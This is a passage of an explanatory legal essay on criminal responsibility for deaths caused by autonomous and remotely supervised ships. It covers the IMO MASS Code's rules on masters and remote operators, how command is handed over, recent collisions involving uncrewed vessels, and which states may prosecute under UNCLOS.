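# Criminal responsibility for deaths caused by autonomous and remotely supervised ships

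## Ships without a crew aboard and the basics of criminal fault

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), or MASS Code, a voluntary set of safety rules from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. It covers ships with nobody aboard as well as ships that carry a nearly ordinary crew and leave one or two jobs to software or to people ashore.

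When a conventional ship causes a death, prosecutors look at the people who were running it, and courts have sent masters (captains) to prison. Prosecutors must also decide whether a person or company committed a crime when the ship is a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), but the people running it may be fifty kilometres away and watching two other ships. National criminal law, not the MASS Code, defines the crimes, and legislators wrote most of it for ships with people on the bridge.

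### Who runs a conventional ship

A ship can be highly automated and still be conventional. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a guide from the shipowners' insurer West P&I, treats a vessel as conventional if seafarers on board navigate and operate it, and its alarms, integrated bridge systems and engine room automation only assist them.

The master is in command but cannot stay awake for a whole voyage, so deck officers take turns as officer of the watch, usually for a few hours at a time. For most of a crossing, the officer of the watch keeps the lookout, checks the radar and alters course, and should call the master when in doubt. Near a port, a pilot with detailed knowledge of the local waters comes aboard and directs the ship's movements. In most places the master stays in command even then and can overrule the pilot.

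A pilot's inattention can be fatal. On 19 July 2024 the bulk carrier Yangze 7 collided with the towing vessel Miss Peggy in the Houston Ship Channel. The Miss Peggy capsized and sank with five crew aboard, and one of them died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reports in *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* (2026) that the pilot directing the Yangze 7 had been on a phone call unrelated to the ship's operation with a pilot directing another vessel.

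The company ashore is the owner or a manager whom the owner hires. It recruits the crew, pays for maintenance, sets the schedule and writes the safety management system, which contains the procedures the crew must follow. The early stage of an investigation is fairly simple on a conventional ship, because the people who could have steered were all on board and the people who decided how many officers to hire were all on land.

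### What changes when functions move

Software can take over a decision made on the bridge, or the person making it can move ashore to a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which some or all of its functions can be operated. The qualified person who works there is a remote operator. IMO's "modes of operation" are autonomous or remotely operated, each with or without people on board.

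Take a small container ship crossing a fjord, with a fishing boat ahead.

| Mode | Who deals with the fishing boat |
|---|---|
| Conventional | The officer of the watch sees it from the bridge and orders a turn. |
| Remotely operated, people aboard | An operator ashore sees it on a camera feed and turns the ship. The crew aboard can take over. |
| Autonomous, people aboard | Navigation software chooses the turn. An officer on the bridge watches and can override it. |
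| Remotely operated, nobody aboard | An operator ashore turns the ship over a data link. If the link drops, the ship has to fall back on some preset behaviour, such as stopping. |
| Autonomous, nobody aboard | Software turns the ship. An operator ashore, perhaps with other ships to watch, may hear of the fishing boat only if the software raises an alert. |

A ship may not fit just one mode in the table. Its mode can change between phases of a voyage and can differ by function. For example, a crew on the bridge may steer while someone on land looks after the engines.

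The commercial appeal lies mostly in the last row. Remote control alone moves the crew without shrinking it much, and Håvard Nordahl, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, wants ships independent enough for one crew to oversee several. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes how a project called SEAMLESS would arrange this. Normally, the shore crew's screens show only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, an alert sounds and the screens switch to a full view of it. If several ships get into trouble at once, another remote crew takes over responsibility. This is a sensible way to run a fleet, but it means that the person a prosecutor would most like to blame may, by design, have seen very little information about the ship until shortly before the collision.

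### What is in service in late 2026

The best-known ships of this kind are Norwegian, and they still have people aboard. Yara Birkeland carries containers of fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Porsgrunn to the harbour at Brevik, a trip of about an hour. By Yara's figures, it can carry 120 standard containers, has a 6.8 MWh battery and reaches a top speed of 15 knots. It made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. Yara reported that regulatory issues kept a crew of three aboard afterwards to monitor it.

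Since then, only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore. According to SINTEF, three ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard, and one chief engineer in a remote operations centre oversees all three. The ships are evidently Yara Birkeland and the grocery distributor ASKO's Marit and Therese, the three that Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* names in describing the same arrangement. Approval came in steps: one vessel in July 2025, two per operator in October 2025, and a trial with three from February 2026. Bridge crews stayed aboard throughout, and Kenneth Vestly, the technician on the first three-ship shift, credited them with making the arrangement work. Marit was designed to cross the Oslofjord with no one aboard, but in July 2026 it still carried two people while awaiting final approval.

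Most vessels that sail with nobody aboard are small. Reach Remote 1, which maps and inspects the seabed, is 24 metres long, and many survey boats are under five. The MASS Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface*, 2026), so boats of that size fall outside it unless a government chooses to apply it to them. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which one control centre on land oversees several vessels that may have no people on board. Haagensen, an executive of the operator, Ocean Infinity, stresses that staff watch and intervene.

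This part of the market is already commercial. Reiner's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) cites a count of 825 designs and prototypes from more than 300 companies, though the figure includes underwater craft and gives little indication of how many are operating on a given day. Large crewless cargo ships are further off. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that the container ship Zhi Fei was the first to complete a fully autonomous cargo voyage from end to end, but describes autonomous ships as "still in their infancy". IMO (2026) also calls the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships "currently limited".

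### No known death so far

A search of the news found no report of a civilian uncrewed or remotely run vessel killing anyone, and no prosecution for such a death. One may still have happened, since a news search could miss a drowning that drew little press. The search also excluded the drone boats that navies use as weapons, which raise questions under the laws of war.

There have been near misses, the closest on the Patapsco River in Baltimore on 7 August 2024, when a 16-foot autonomous boat hit a rowing scull moments after the rower jumped into the water. The boat was being tested with its collision avoidance system off, as the test required, and a crew in a second boat was there to observe. The Coast Guard found that this crew was smaller than planned and failed to stay attentive, and that the test departed from its proposed location and procedures, according to Professional Mariner's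 *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*.

Three days later, on Lake Erie, a 45-foot pleasure boat hit a 15.7-foot research vessel belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). One person suffered a minor injury. The research vessel was holding position by itself, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. About a foot of its hull showed above the water, and it could not sound a warning, assess traffic or get out of the way. A remote pilot was monitoring it from shore, but *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the NTSB considered this monitoring passive and inadequate for the conditions.

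The third collision happened in a wind farm off the English coast on 19 September 2025. Iceni Legend, a 22.4-metre boat taking technicians to a turbine, struck the 4.58-metre survey vessel X18, which sank. The six people on Iceni Legend were unhurt. *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), gives no causes yet.

In both American cases, someone was responsible for watching the vessel and did it badly, but nobody died, and no court has had to decide what the criminal law expects of such a person. If the Baltimore rower had jumped too late and died, there would probably be a precedent by now, or at least a reasoned decision not to prosecute. For now, the answer has to come from cases in which masters, pilots and managers of crewed ships faced charges, and from the new rules on what people who supervise a MASS must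 be able to do. Neither source fits exactly, because the old cases assume a person on the scene and the new rules are a safety code with no penalties.

### The parts of a criminal case

Suppose a remote operator is watching three ships and starts a private phone call. An alert comes up for one of the ships, but the operator does not look, and the ship runs down a rowing boat and drowns the rower. Most people would call that a crime, but a prosecutor has to break it down into its legal elements.

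There must be a person who had a legal duty to take care. In many countries a company counts as a person for this purpose. Navigation software does not, no matter how many of the decisions it made. An operator on shift probably owes a duty to people in the ship's path. The master, if that is someone else, may also owe one, and so may whoever assigned three ships to one operator.

That person must have breached the duty by falling short of what it required. Ignoring an alert looks like a clear breach, but less so if the system had already raised forty false alerts that day and the company had told operators to use their judgement.

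The breach must meet the level of fault that the offence requires. Some offences require only ordinary negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same role would take. Others require gross negligence, which is negligence so bad that the law treats it as criminal. The standard depends on the country and the charge, and it can decide the outcome of the case.

The breach must also have caused the death. If a remote operator was on the phone when the alert came, but it came five seconds before the impact and the ship needed a minute to turn, the phone call made no difference.

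In English and American courts, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt against a particular defendant. If the operator, the installer and the fleet manager were each a little careless, a court cannot convict the operator for their combined carelessness. This problem will come up often because automation spreads a ship's decisions over more people than a conventional bridge crew.

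### Compensation and safety inquiries are different

The rower's family may receive money whether or not anyone goes to prison. Comité Maritime International (2024), an association that works to make maritime law uniform, explained to IMO's legal committee that an error by a master or crew member can have two legal consequences. The person who made the error can face personal liability, which may be criminal, and the shipowner, as employer, must pay for the mistakes of people working on the owner's behalf. Lawyers call the owner's responsibility vicarious liability, and claimants depend on it because employees rarely have enough money to pay. The owner can usually cap the payment at a sum based on the ship's tonnage.

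Civil law is also less strict about who or what was at fault. The 1910 treaty on collisions refers to the fault "of the vessel", and some countries treat a hidden defect as such a fault. For pollution, wreck removal and the deaths of passengers, IMO's conventions make the owner pay up to a limit without proof of fault. Comité Maritime International expects the owner to be liable for a remote operator's negligent navigation much as for a conventional officer's, wherever the operator is. These rules largely settle who pays, but not whether the operator is criminally responsible, and the operator would have to serve any sentence personally.

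The association worries more about an accident in which everyone involved can show that they took proper care, which leaves the victim with nobody to claim against. That gap in compensation needs filling, but a criminal court would acquit on the same facts, and that may well be the right outcome.

A safety investigation has a third purpose, which is to prevent future accidents. The British regulations that MAIB prints at the front of its X18 report make this the sole objective. Investigators do not determine liability, and they apportion blame only so far as that objective requires. Their reports are inadmissible in court proceedings about liability unless the Chief Inspector or a court decides otherwise. So when the NTSB concludes that distraction and a poor lookout caused the Yangze 7 collision, it has not found anyone guilty, and a prosecutor would have to prove the same thing afresh.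 Even a thorough and correct safety inquiry can leave open most of what a criminal court needs to know. The Lake Erie inquiry ended in six safety recommendations, including one that the Coast Guard write national standards for uncrewed vessels.

### The order of the questions

After a death, the criminal law questions are easiest to answer in this order, because the answer to an early question often narrows or ends the case against a particular defendant.

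1. Who was in command of the ship, and who was supervising it, at the time?
2. Does any country's criminal law reach that person, who may have been ashore and abroad?
3. What did the collision rules require of the ship, and did it comply?
4. Could anyone have intervened in time to prevent the death?
5. Was the fault serious enough to be a crime?
6. Should the company, its managers or the developer of the software answer as well, or instead?

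## Establishing who was in command

After a death on a conventional ship, investigators can usually identify the master easily from the crew list, and the master was aboard. The master of a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) may have been at a desk ashore, may have come on shift ten minutes before the collision, and may have been sitting next to the person who had the controls.

IMO's MASS Code contains the first worldwide rules on who commands an autonomous or remotely supervised ship. The rules are short, and lawyers on both sides of a prosecution would examine every word. In references to the Code, II/8.7.3 means paragraph 8.7.3 of part II.

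### The master

Under II/8.7.3, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene when necessary, so neither software nor a company can hold the post. II/14.2.1.10 makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times", including when the master is asleep. Masters of conventional ships likewise remain responsible while an officer of the watch is on the bridge. A master who fails in this responsibility has not necessarily committed a crime.

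The Code defines 44 terms, but "master" is not one of them. A prosecutor would normally have to take the definition from national law.

The master may work on board or at a remote operations centre (II/14.2.1.11), but should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board" (II/14.2.1.12). On a ship arranged like Yara Birkeland, with a bridge crew aboard and the chief engineer ashore, the master should therefore be on the ship. If anyone was aboard, investigators should look for the master there before looking ashore.

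The word "persons" in II/14.2.1.12 is broad enough to include a pilot, a repair technician or a stowaway, and in a rescue the rule conflicts with III/21.2.4. Under that provision, survivors picked up by a crewless ship should have a way to talk to the remote operations centre, so the drafters evidently expected the master to stay ashore even with people on board. A court would probably read II/14.2.1.12 as covering only people whose presence the operator had planned, but the text has no such limit.

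Several masters may be responsible for a ship during one voyage (II/14.2.1.13), but only one at any time (II/14.2.1.14). This arrangement suits shift work ashore. When command passes to a remote operations centre, within a centre or between centres, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility (II/14.2.1.15). Situational awareness here means perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. Paragraph 14.2.1.15 does not cover a handover from the centre back to a master on board, perhaps because the drafters thought the ordinary rules for joining a ship were enough.

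Handing over command is different from handing over the controls. Under III/18.2.5, only one location should have the controls at a time, displays in the centre and on the ship should clearly show which one, and the ship should stay under control during the transfer. The person with the controls need not be the master, just as the officer steering a conventional ship usually is not. An electronic record that desk 4 had the controls at 02:14 therefore shows that whoever was at desk 4 had them, but the master may have been someone else.

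### Remote operators and crew

The Code has separate provisions for everyone who manages the ship's operation, on board or ashore. Under II/8.7.1, they should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, supervise the system, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. Under II/8.7.4, they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control.

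Under II/8.7.2, the most demanding provision in the chapter, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" the responsibilities of autonomous functions, and do so "without risk to the outcome of the task".

Nobody could meet this if it were a literal standard of personal conduct. An operator with three ships cannot take over all three at once, and so would be in breach from the start of the shift. Going to the toilet without a relief would also be a breach. Any takeover also carries some risk, because the person taking over needs time to understand the situation.

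A better reading takes account of the rest of the paragraph, which is about how to allocate functions between people and software. The allocation should rest on the understanding that operation without any human interaction has limitations, and "therefore" people should be ready to step in. Read this way, the paragraph mainly sets a design condition that nobody should give a function to software unless a person can take it back. If one operator could never have coped with three simultaneous alerts, the mistake was in the staffing plan. II/8.7.4 supports this reading because it concerns what the operator should receive. An operator who had a clear alert and two minutes to act, but spent them on a private call, has failed under either reading.

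No court has chosen between these readings. A prosecutor could quote II/8.7.2 alone, and the defence would answer with II/8.7.4.

Friedman (2026) raises a more basic objection in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Working from a late draft, she argues that the demand for human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and that II/8.7.2 acknowledges the contradiction without elaborating. Under the adopted wording, the conflict is smaller than she suggests. A system counts as autonomous if, under specified conditions, it can determine what to do without human intervention, even if somebody is standing by. Her practical question, whether any function can be completely autonomous under these rules, is harder to answer. If a qualified person must always be ready to step in, an owner hoping to run several ships with one crew may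 save less than expected.

It also matters whom a court would compare a remote operator with. Under II/14.4.2, remote operators should have qualifications no lower than those in STCW, IMO's convention on the training and watchkeeping of seafarers. But under II/14.1.2, the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles in the remote operations centre. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) identifies this "may" as one of a few points in the Code of specific interest to the Institute's members, who are maritime professionals. Where a flag state has applied STCW in full, a prosecutor has a good argument that a remote operator should be held to the standard of a reasonable ship's officer. Otherwise, the standard is more open to dispute.

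### How governments arrived at these rules

The work began with a scoping exercise, in which IMO's committees searched their treaties for rules that assumed people on board. The Maritime Safety Committee finished its part in May 2021. It listed the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" among the high-priority problems, particularly for remotely controlled and fully autonomous ships. It also asked whether a remote operator is a seafarer.

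These questions involve safety, liability and port formalities, so the safety, legal and facilitation committees set up a joint working group. In April 2023 the group agreed on three principles that appear almost unchanged in the Code. A ship should have a human master whatever its degree of autonomy. The master might not need to be on board, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else is on board. The master should always have the means to intervene.

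There was more disagreement at the group's next meeting, in May 2024. According to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), one delegation argued that the wording on the master's overriding authority in IMO's existing safety management rules implied a master on board. It accepted that a master might sometimes work ashore, but wanted clear conditions for the transfer of responsibility. Another view was that a master could work from a remote operations centre and delegate tasks, as long as there were backup plans and a sufficient connection.

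The hardest case was a ship with people aboard, a master ashore and a failed data link. Delegates discussed having someone on board with a master's qualifications stand in until the link was restored, but the objection was that qualifications alone would not settle whether that person could take over. Delegates also worried about masters changing every few hours with the watch schedule, although this is common in the ferry industry. The group agreed that a master may delegate tasks but not the overriding responsibility and authority. It left the question of a master ashore with crew aboard to the safety committee.

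Most of the final wording came from a 2025 proposal sponsored by Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, the transport workers' federation ITF and the Nautical Institute. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft dated 11 March, shows the earlier text and the sponsors' changes side by side.

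| Issue | Earlier text | March 2025 draft proposal | Adopted Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the master be aboard if others are? | Yes, but in square brackets, because delegates had not agreed | Yes, without brackets | Yes |
| Can crew aboard overrule remote operators? | Yes, on the safety of people aboard and operations | No general rule; clear lines of authority and responsibility instead | As in the proposal |
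| Can a voyage have several masters? | Yes, one at a time | Yes, if the flag state approves the manning levels | Yes, one at a time, with no separate approval condition |
| Must someone aboard be the designated responsible person? | Yes, with an emergency plan | No; an emergency plan sets out everyone's role | No; the company should have contingency plans |

The draft also contained alternative wording that allowed the master to work from a certified remote operations centre except where seafarers and other persons were on board. The two versions differ little in practice, but the adopted one is more direct because it puts the master on the ship rather than only withholding permission to work ashore.

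The sponsors dropped the crew's power to overrule people ashore because they thought authority should not depend on location alone. They preferred to have the flag state decide which tasks a remote operator could safely perform. For example, a person ashore should not certify that it is safe to work in an enclosed space, such as a tank with bad air. This is sensible, but it means that each ship's paperwork, rather than the Code, will determine who has authority over a task. If a deckhand shouts to stop and a remote operator carries on, investigators will have to find out which of them the company had put in charge of that task. The master's position is clearer because the company's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority (II/11.2.3.5), so a master on board can overrule the operator ashore.

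The sponsors wanted remote watchkeepers to meet STCW qualification requirements as if they were serving on a seagoing ship, to avoid a "two-tier system". Another provision lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the bridge, so that watchkeeping rules can extend to it. That provision stayed in, although IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records one delegation's objection that nobody yet had enough experience of such centres to decide this.

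Negotiators postponed deciding whether one master may be responsible for several ships at once, the question that matters most for the business model. In 2023 the joint working group supported the idea in principle and left the conditions for later. Two years later, the sponsors noted that no detailed discussion had taken place and suggested waiting until after the voluntary Code. The adopted text limits the number of masters per ship but has no rule on how many ships one master may take on. Neither a prosecutor nor a company could therefore cite a paragraph that settles whether a master may take on three crewless ships.

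The committee also decided in May 2026 that the Code needed no separate provisions, for now, on delegating the master's tasks. The 2024 principle that others can take on the master's tasks but not the overriding responsibility therefore appears only in a meeting report.

### A voluntary code in a criminal court

The committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Because the Code is voluntary, the resolution only invites governments to give effect to it, and its provisions use "should" where a binding treaty would use "shall". Breaching a provision is an offence only if national law makes it one. At the May session, one state urged that the preamble emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability.

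In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* (2026), the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz separates operational responsibility, which the Code assigns, from civil and criminal liability, which it leaves to other law. But he expects the way flag states apply the Code to influence what governments and industry regard as reasonable.

The Code could matter a great deal in a negligence case. Courts in England and the United States often consider industry standards when deciding what reasonable care involved, but they don't treat those standards as conclusive. If most operators cite II/14.2.1.15 and give an incoming master fifteen minutes to review the situation, a company that gives none would have to explain why. The Code can also help a defendant, because a master who followed it closely will be harder to portray as reckless. Its weight will depend on the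 country and the charge, and there is no judgment yet to go by.

The ship's own certificate may be better evidence than the Code itself. A flag state that applies the Code issues a safety certificate with an attached record of what the ship may do, in which mode and under whose supervision. An operator who ignored that record departed from an arrangement the flag state approved for that particular ship, which is worse than ignoring general advice. Investigators should also check which parts of the Code the flag state waived. Part II, which contains the rules on the master and on oversight, always applies, but the flag state can agree to waive chapters of part III, including the provisions on override and on transferring the controls.

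### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

Much of the debate about autonomous machines concerns a "responsibility gap", where a machine does harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Da Luz thinks the risk at sea is more precisely a "capability gap". Someone always holds the title of master, but that person may lack the information, time, authority or means of intervention that the job requires.

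Da Luz finds provisions in the Code that address each part of the problem. On information, software should give operators accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information and let them check its behaviour at any time (II/10.7). It should also be explainable, which Da Luz takes to mean that the master must be able to judge whether an output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for, but need not be able to reconstruct every step of a computation.

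The Code's provisions on time include the "ample time" of II/8.7.4 and III/16.5, under which the override for the navigation system should be immediate, simple to use and independent of the system it overrides. Lines of authority between the people aboard and ashore should be clear. A desk that handles several ships should sort alerts by ship and be able to pass some of them to another desk (II/13.4.2). Da Luz adds that investigators must be able to reconstruct afterwards whether intervention was realistic. The Code has rules on data logging for this purpose.

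Provision II/13.3.9, which he does not discuss, may help most in court. Under it, the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. A master who has gone home for the night and cannot see alerts does not meet that standard, so either command should have passed to someone else or the company should have arranged access from home.

This is a fairly complete answer on paper, but the provisions on information, time and authority contain no numbers. They set no minimum warning time, no maximum number of ships per operator and no length for a handover. IMO had reasons for this, since a slow ship in open water and a ferry in a crowded harbour need very different margins. But as a result, the capability gap will be closed on some ships and left open on others, depending on how carefully each flag state examined the design. An immediate override is also of little use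 to an operator who is looking at another ship. Saudi Arabia proposed provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee postponed them to the trial period that follows adoption.

Da Luz's best example is rescue. The law of the sea has long expected masters to help people in danger, but a master ashore may be unable to because the ship has no crew to pull anyone out of the water. Under the Code, each ship should therefore have its own rescue plan and equipment that works without a crew (III/21.2). If the owner never fitted that equipment, it would be hard to justify prosecuting the master for failing in a duty that nobody could perform. The owner would be much more exposed to prosecution.

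### The timetable to binding rules

IMO plans to make the Code mandatory after an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary version works. The committee agreed in May 2026 to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it. That discussion and the design of a reporting template and a data repository were left to the committee's next session.

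The outcome is not yet known. IMO's letter of invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so the session had not begun as of early December.

Development of the mandatory code is to follow in 2028, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. Da Luz gives July 2030 as the deadline for adoption and January 2032 for entry into force. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it accepted it might have to revisit. Some delay would be unsurprising, given that the phase had no framework six months after the Code's adoption. Courts dealing with a death in the next five years will almost certainly be working with the voluntary text.

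Da Luz suggests using the trial period to test transfers of command between centres, weak connections, competing alerts from several ships, and override attempts under time pressure. He argues that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine trips. They would also give courts evidence they now lack about how quickly a competent remote master can take over.

### Naming the master at a given minute

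Suppose a crewless container ship runs down a fishing boat at 02:14. Two masters are at the remote operations centre that night, one finishing a shift and the other starting one.

Investigators would begin with the minimum safe manning document, which sets out the smallest crew the flag state allows the ship to operate with. Under the Code, it should define each role and state whether someone aboard or a remote operator fills it (II/14.2.1.4 and 5). A centre that runs several ships should have one such document for each ship, plus an approved overall plan for watchkeeping (II/5.9.4). In this case the document would show that the master's post was ashore, but it would not normally show who held it, because manning documents list posts and qualifications rather than names. Investigators would look for names in the records that the company should keep to prove that it complied (II/5.9.5), most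 obviously the duty roster.

The March 2025 draft of the Code proposed that the company issue a crew list covering both remote operators and seafarers aboard, which would have made it simpler to establish who was in command. The adopted Code has no such provision.

The next document is the task allocation summary, which describes how people and machines divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The record attached to the certificate adds a table for each phase of the voyage, listing the mode of operation, who or what performs each function, who supervises it, and where. For the stretch of water where the collision happened, these papers might show that software handled collision avoidance and a remote operator supervised it from the centre. Investigators would then know which role was supposed to be watching. The summary should also let them judge whether the human operators'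 workload was realistic.

The last step is the handover, for which the evidence may be poor. The Code has no specific handover record, only the general requirement for time, resources and procedures, though the ship's record should list the conditions for transferring control. Any other evidence has to come from what the company chose to write down, electronic logs and any voice recordings.

Imagine that the sources disagree:

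- The roster has the incoming master on duty from 02:00.
- The system log shows the controls moving to the incoming master's desk at 02:05.
- A handover form gives 02:00 as the time when command passed, but the incoming master signed it at 02:20, six minutes after the collision.
- Both masters remember that the briefing was still going on at 02:14.

Only one of them can have been the master at 02:14. The log shows only who had the controls, and the Code does not specify which act transfers command. If command passed on signature under the company's procedure, the outgoing master was still in command fourteen minutes after the shift ended, although the controls were at someone else's desk. If command passed automatically at 02:00, the incoming master took responsibility before understanding the situation, which II/14.2.1.15 should prevent.

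The form is the least reliable evidence because someone completed it after the collision. The two masters' words and actions before 02:14 are better evidence. If the incoming master had said "I have the ship" at 02:10 and begun giving orders, most courts would probably accept that as taking command, regardless of the form. If the briefing was unfinished and nobody had said anything of the kind, the outgoing master was most likely still in command. A company could avoid this dispute by having the incoming master confirm acceptance on screen, with a time stamp, before the system released the controls.

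Identifying the master does not rule out criminal responsibility for the remote operator who was supervising the ship, or for whoever scheduled a handover during the busiest part of the passage. Investigators would also check the roster, the task allocation summary and the watchkeeping plan to find out what each of them was supposed to do.

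## Checking whether criminal law reaches a supervisor ashore

Suppose investigators conclude that the outgoing master was still in command at 02:14. The crewless container ship sails under the Liberian flag. The master is Polish and works in a remote operations centre in Norway. The Irish fishing boat sank 60 nautical miles off Ireland with two Irish fishermen aboard.

A prosecutor may have no case against a master, however badly the master behaved. International law may bar the prosecutor's country from bringing one, or that country's statutes may describe the offender in words that fit only somebody on a ship.

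### Who may prosecute after a collision on the high seas

Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty that divides authority at sea between states, applies after a collision or other "incident of navigation" on the high seas. Only the flag state and the accused's state of nationality may then prosecute the master or "any other person in the service of the ship". Only the flag state may order the ship's detention, even for an investigation.

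For this purpose the high seas begin where a coastal state's territorial sea ends, at most 12 nautical miles from its coast. The state has sovereignty over its territorial sea. Beyond that, out to 200 nautical miles, it may have an exclusive economic zone, with rights over resources such as fish and oil. Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, note that article 58 extends the high-seas rules to that zone. The Irish boat therefore sank in waters where article 97 applies.

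The rule is a reaction to the 1927 judgment in the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus hit the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the ship's officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court convicted him along with the collier's captain. France protested that only France could try a French officer for what he did on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court found no rule that stopped Turkey from treating deaths on a Turkish ship as if they had happened on Turkish soil.

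Shipowners and ships' officers disliked the result because it exposed an officer to arrest in a foreign port and perhaps to a second trial at home. Governments responded with a convention on criminal jurisdiction after collisions, concluded in Brussels on 10 May 1952 and in force from 20 November 1955, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. A 1958 treaty on the high seas restricted prosecutions in much the same way, and article 97 of UNCLOS adopted its wording. The United States never joined UNCLOS but is a party to the 1958 treaty.

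### Whether a remote operator is "in the service of the ship"

Article 97 applies more easily to a master ashore, because it names the master and sets no condition on where the master works. It covers a remote operator who is not the master only if the operator counts as "any other person in the service of the ship". The ordinary meaning of that phrase seems wide enough, since someone who steers a ship for eight hours is serving it and the drafters did not write "on board".

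A 1999 judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, about a tanker called the Saiga, gives some support for linking a supervisor ashore to the ship's flag state. The tribunal treated the ship, everything on it and "every person involved or interested in its operations" as a unit linked to the flag state. Halog and Margat doubt that the phrase covers people in a control room ashore, because the judges were dealing with people and cargo physically connected with the ship.

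They read UNCLOS more narrowly themselves. They argue that its high-seas provisions cover only areas of sea, so the flag state's powers under article 94 do not extend to a building on land, and that "crew" in that article excludes the people who work there. They say most other scholars read "crew" more broadly. The argument may hold for article 94, but it works poorly for article 97, which depends on where the ship was. A ship that collides 60 miles out is on the high seas wherever its operator was sitting.

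A stronger objection is that the article's purpose is to protect seafarers from arrest by whichever country their ship visits next. An operator who works in Norway every day is already under Norwegian authority, so a Norwegian court might side with the prosecutor and hold that the article was not meant to protect such a person. The text still favours the operator, and no court has ruled on the point.

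The answer decides which states international law allows to prosecute:

| State | 60 miles out, article 97 covers the accused | 60 miles out, it does not | Five miles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia (the ship's flag) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poland (nationality of the accused) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norway (the control room) | No | Yes, because the conduct happened there | Yes, for the same reason |
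| Ireland (the victims and their boat) | No | Yes, on the reasoning in Lotus | Yes, because the deaths happened there |

On the broader reading, neither the state with the suspect and the records nor the state that lost two citizens can prosecute. If the accused is Norwegian, however, Norway can prosecute as the state of nationality. The problem would rarely arise at a centre that hires only local staff, but it could arise often at one that recruits ships' officers internationally.

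A software developer or company director is harder to describe as serving the ship. If article 97 does not cover them, they could face prosecution in more countries than the operator could.

### A control room in a third country

Liberia can do little with its right to prosecute unless it has access to the master and the evidence. Under the Lotus judgment, a state may not exercise "its power in any form" in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it, which in practice usually means getting that state's consent. Liberian investigators therefore need Norway's agreement before they can search the control room, seize its logs or make an arrest.

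Halog and Margat contrast a fixed control room with a conventional ship, which can sail home for inspection or be inspected by other states when it calls at their ports. The state where the control room is located has full powers to search it, but article 94 does not require that state to police a ship flying another state's flag. Halog and Margat cite a Comité Maritime International survey of 12 states with a large share of world tonnage. Some saw no legal or practical obstacle to a control room outside the flag state, while others raised conflicting laws and enforcement problems.

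From this they conclude that present law bars a flag state from registering an autonomous ship whose control room is abroad, because the state could not control the ship effectively. That seems too strict. States already depend on one another for extradition and evidence in most cross-border crime, and many conventional ships seldom visit their flag state either. But relying on another country's cooperation is a real weakness, and a flag state can deal with it before any accident by refusing to approve a control room in a country that has not promised to cooperate.

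### Collisions in territorial waters

If the fishing boat sinks five miles from the Irish coast, article 97 no longer applies, and Ireland can prosecute for deaths in its own territory. Article 27 of UNCLOS restrains a coastal state from making arrests or investigating aboard a foreign ship that is only passing through, when the crime took place on board during the passage. A crewless ship has nobody aboard to arrest, and the restraint does not apply anyway when the consequences of the crime extend to the coastal state, as they plainly do when two local fishermen drown.

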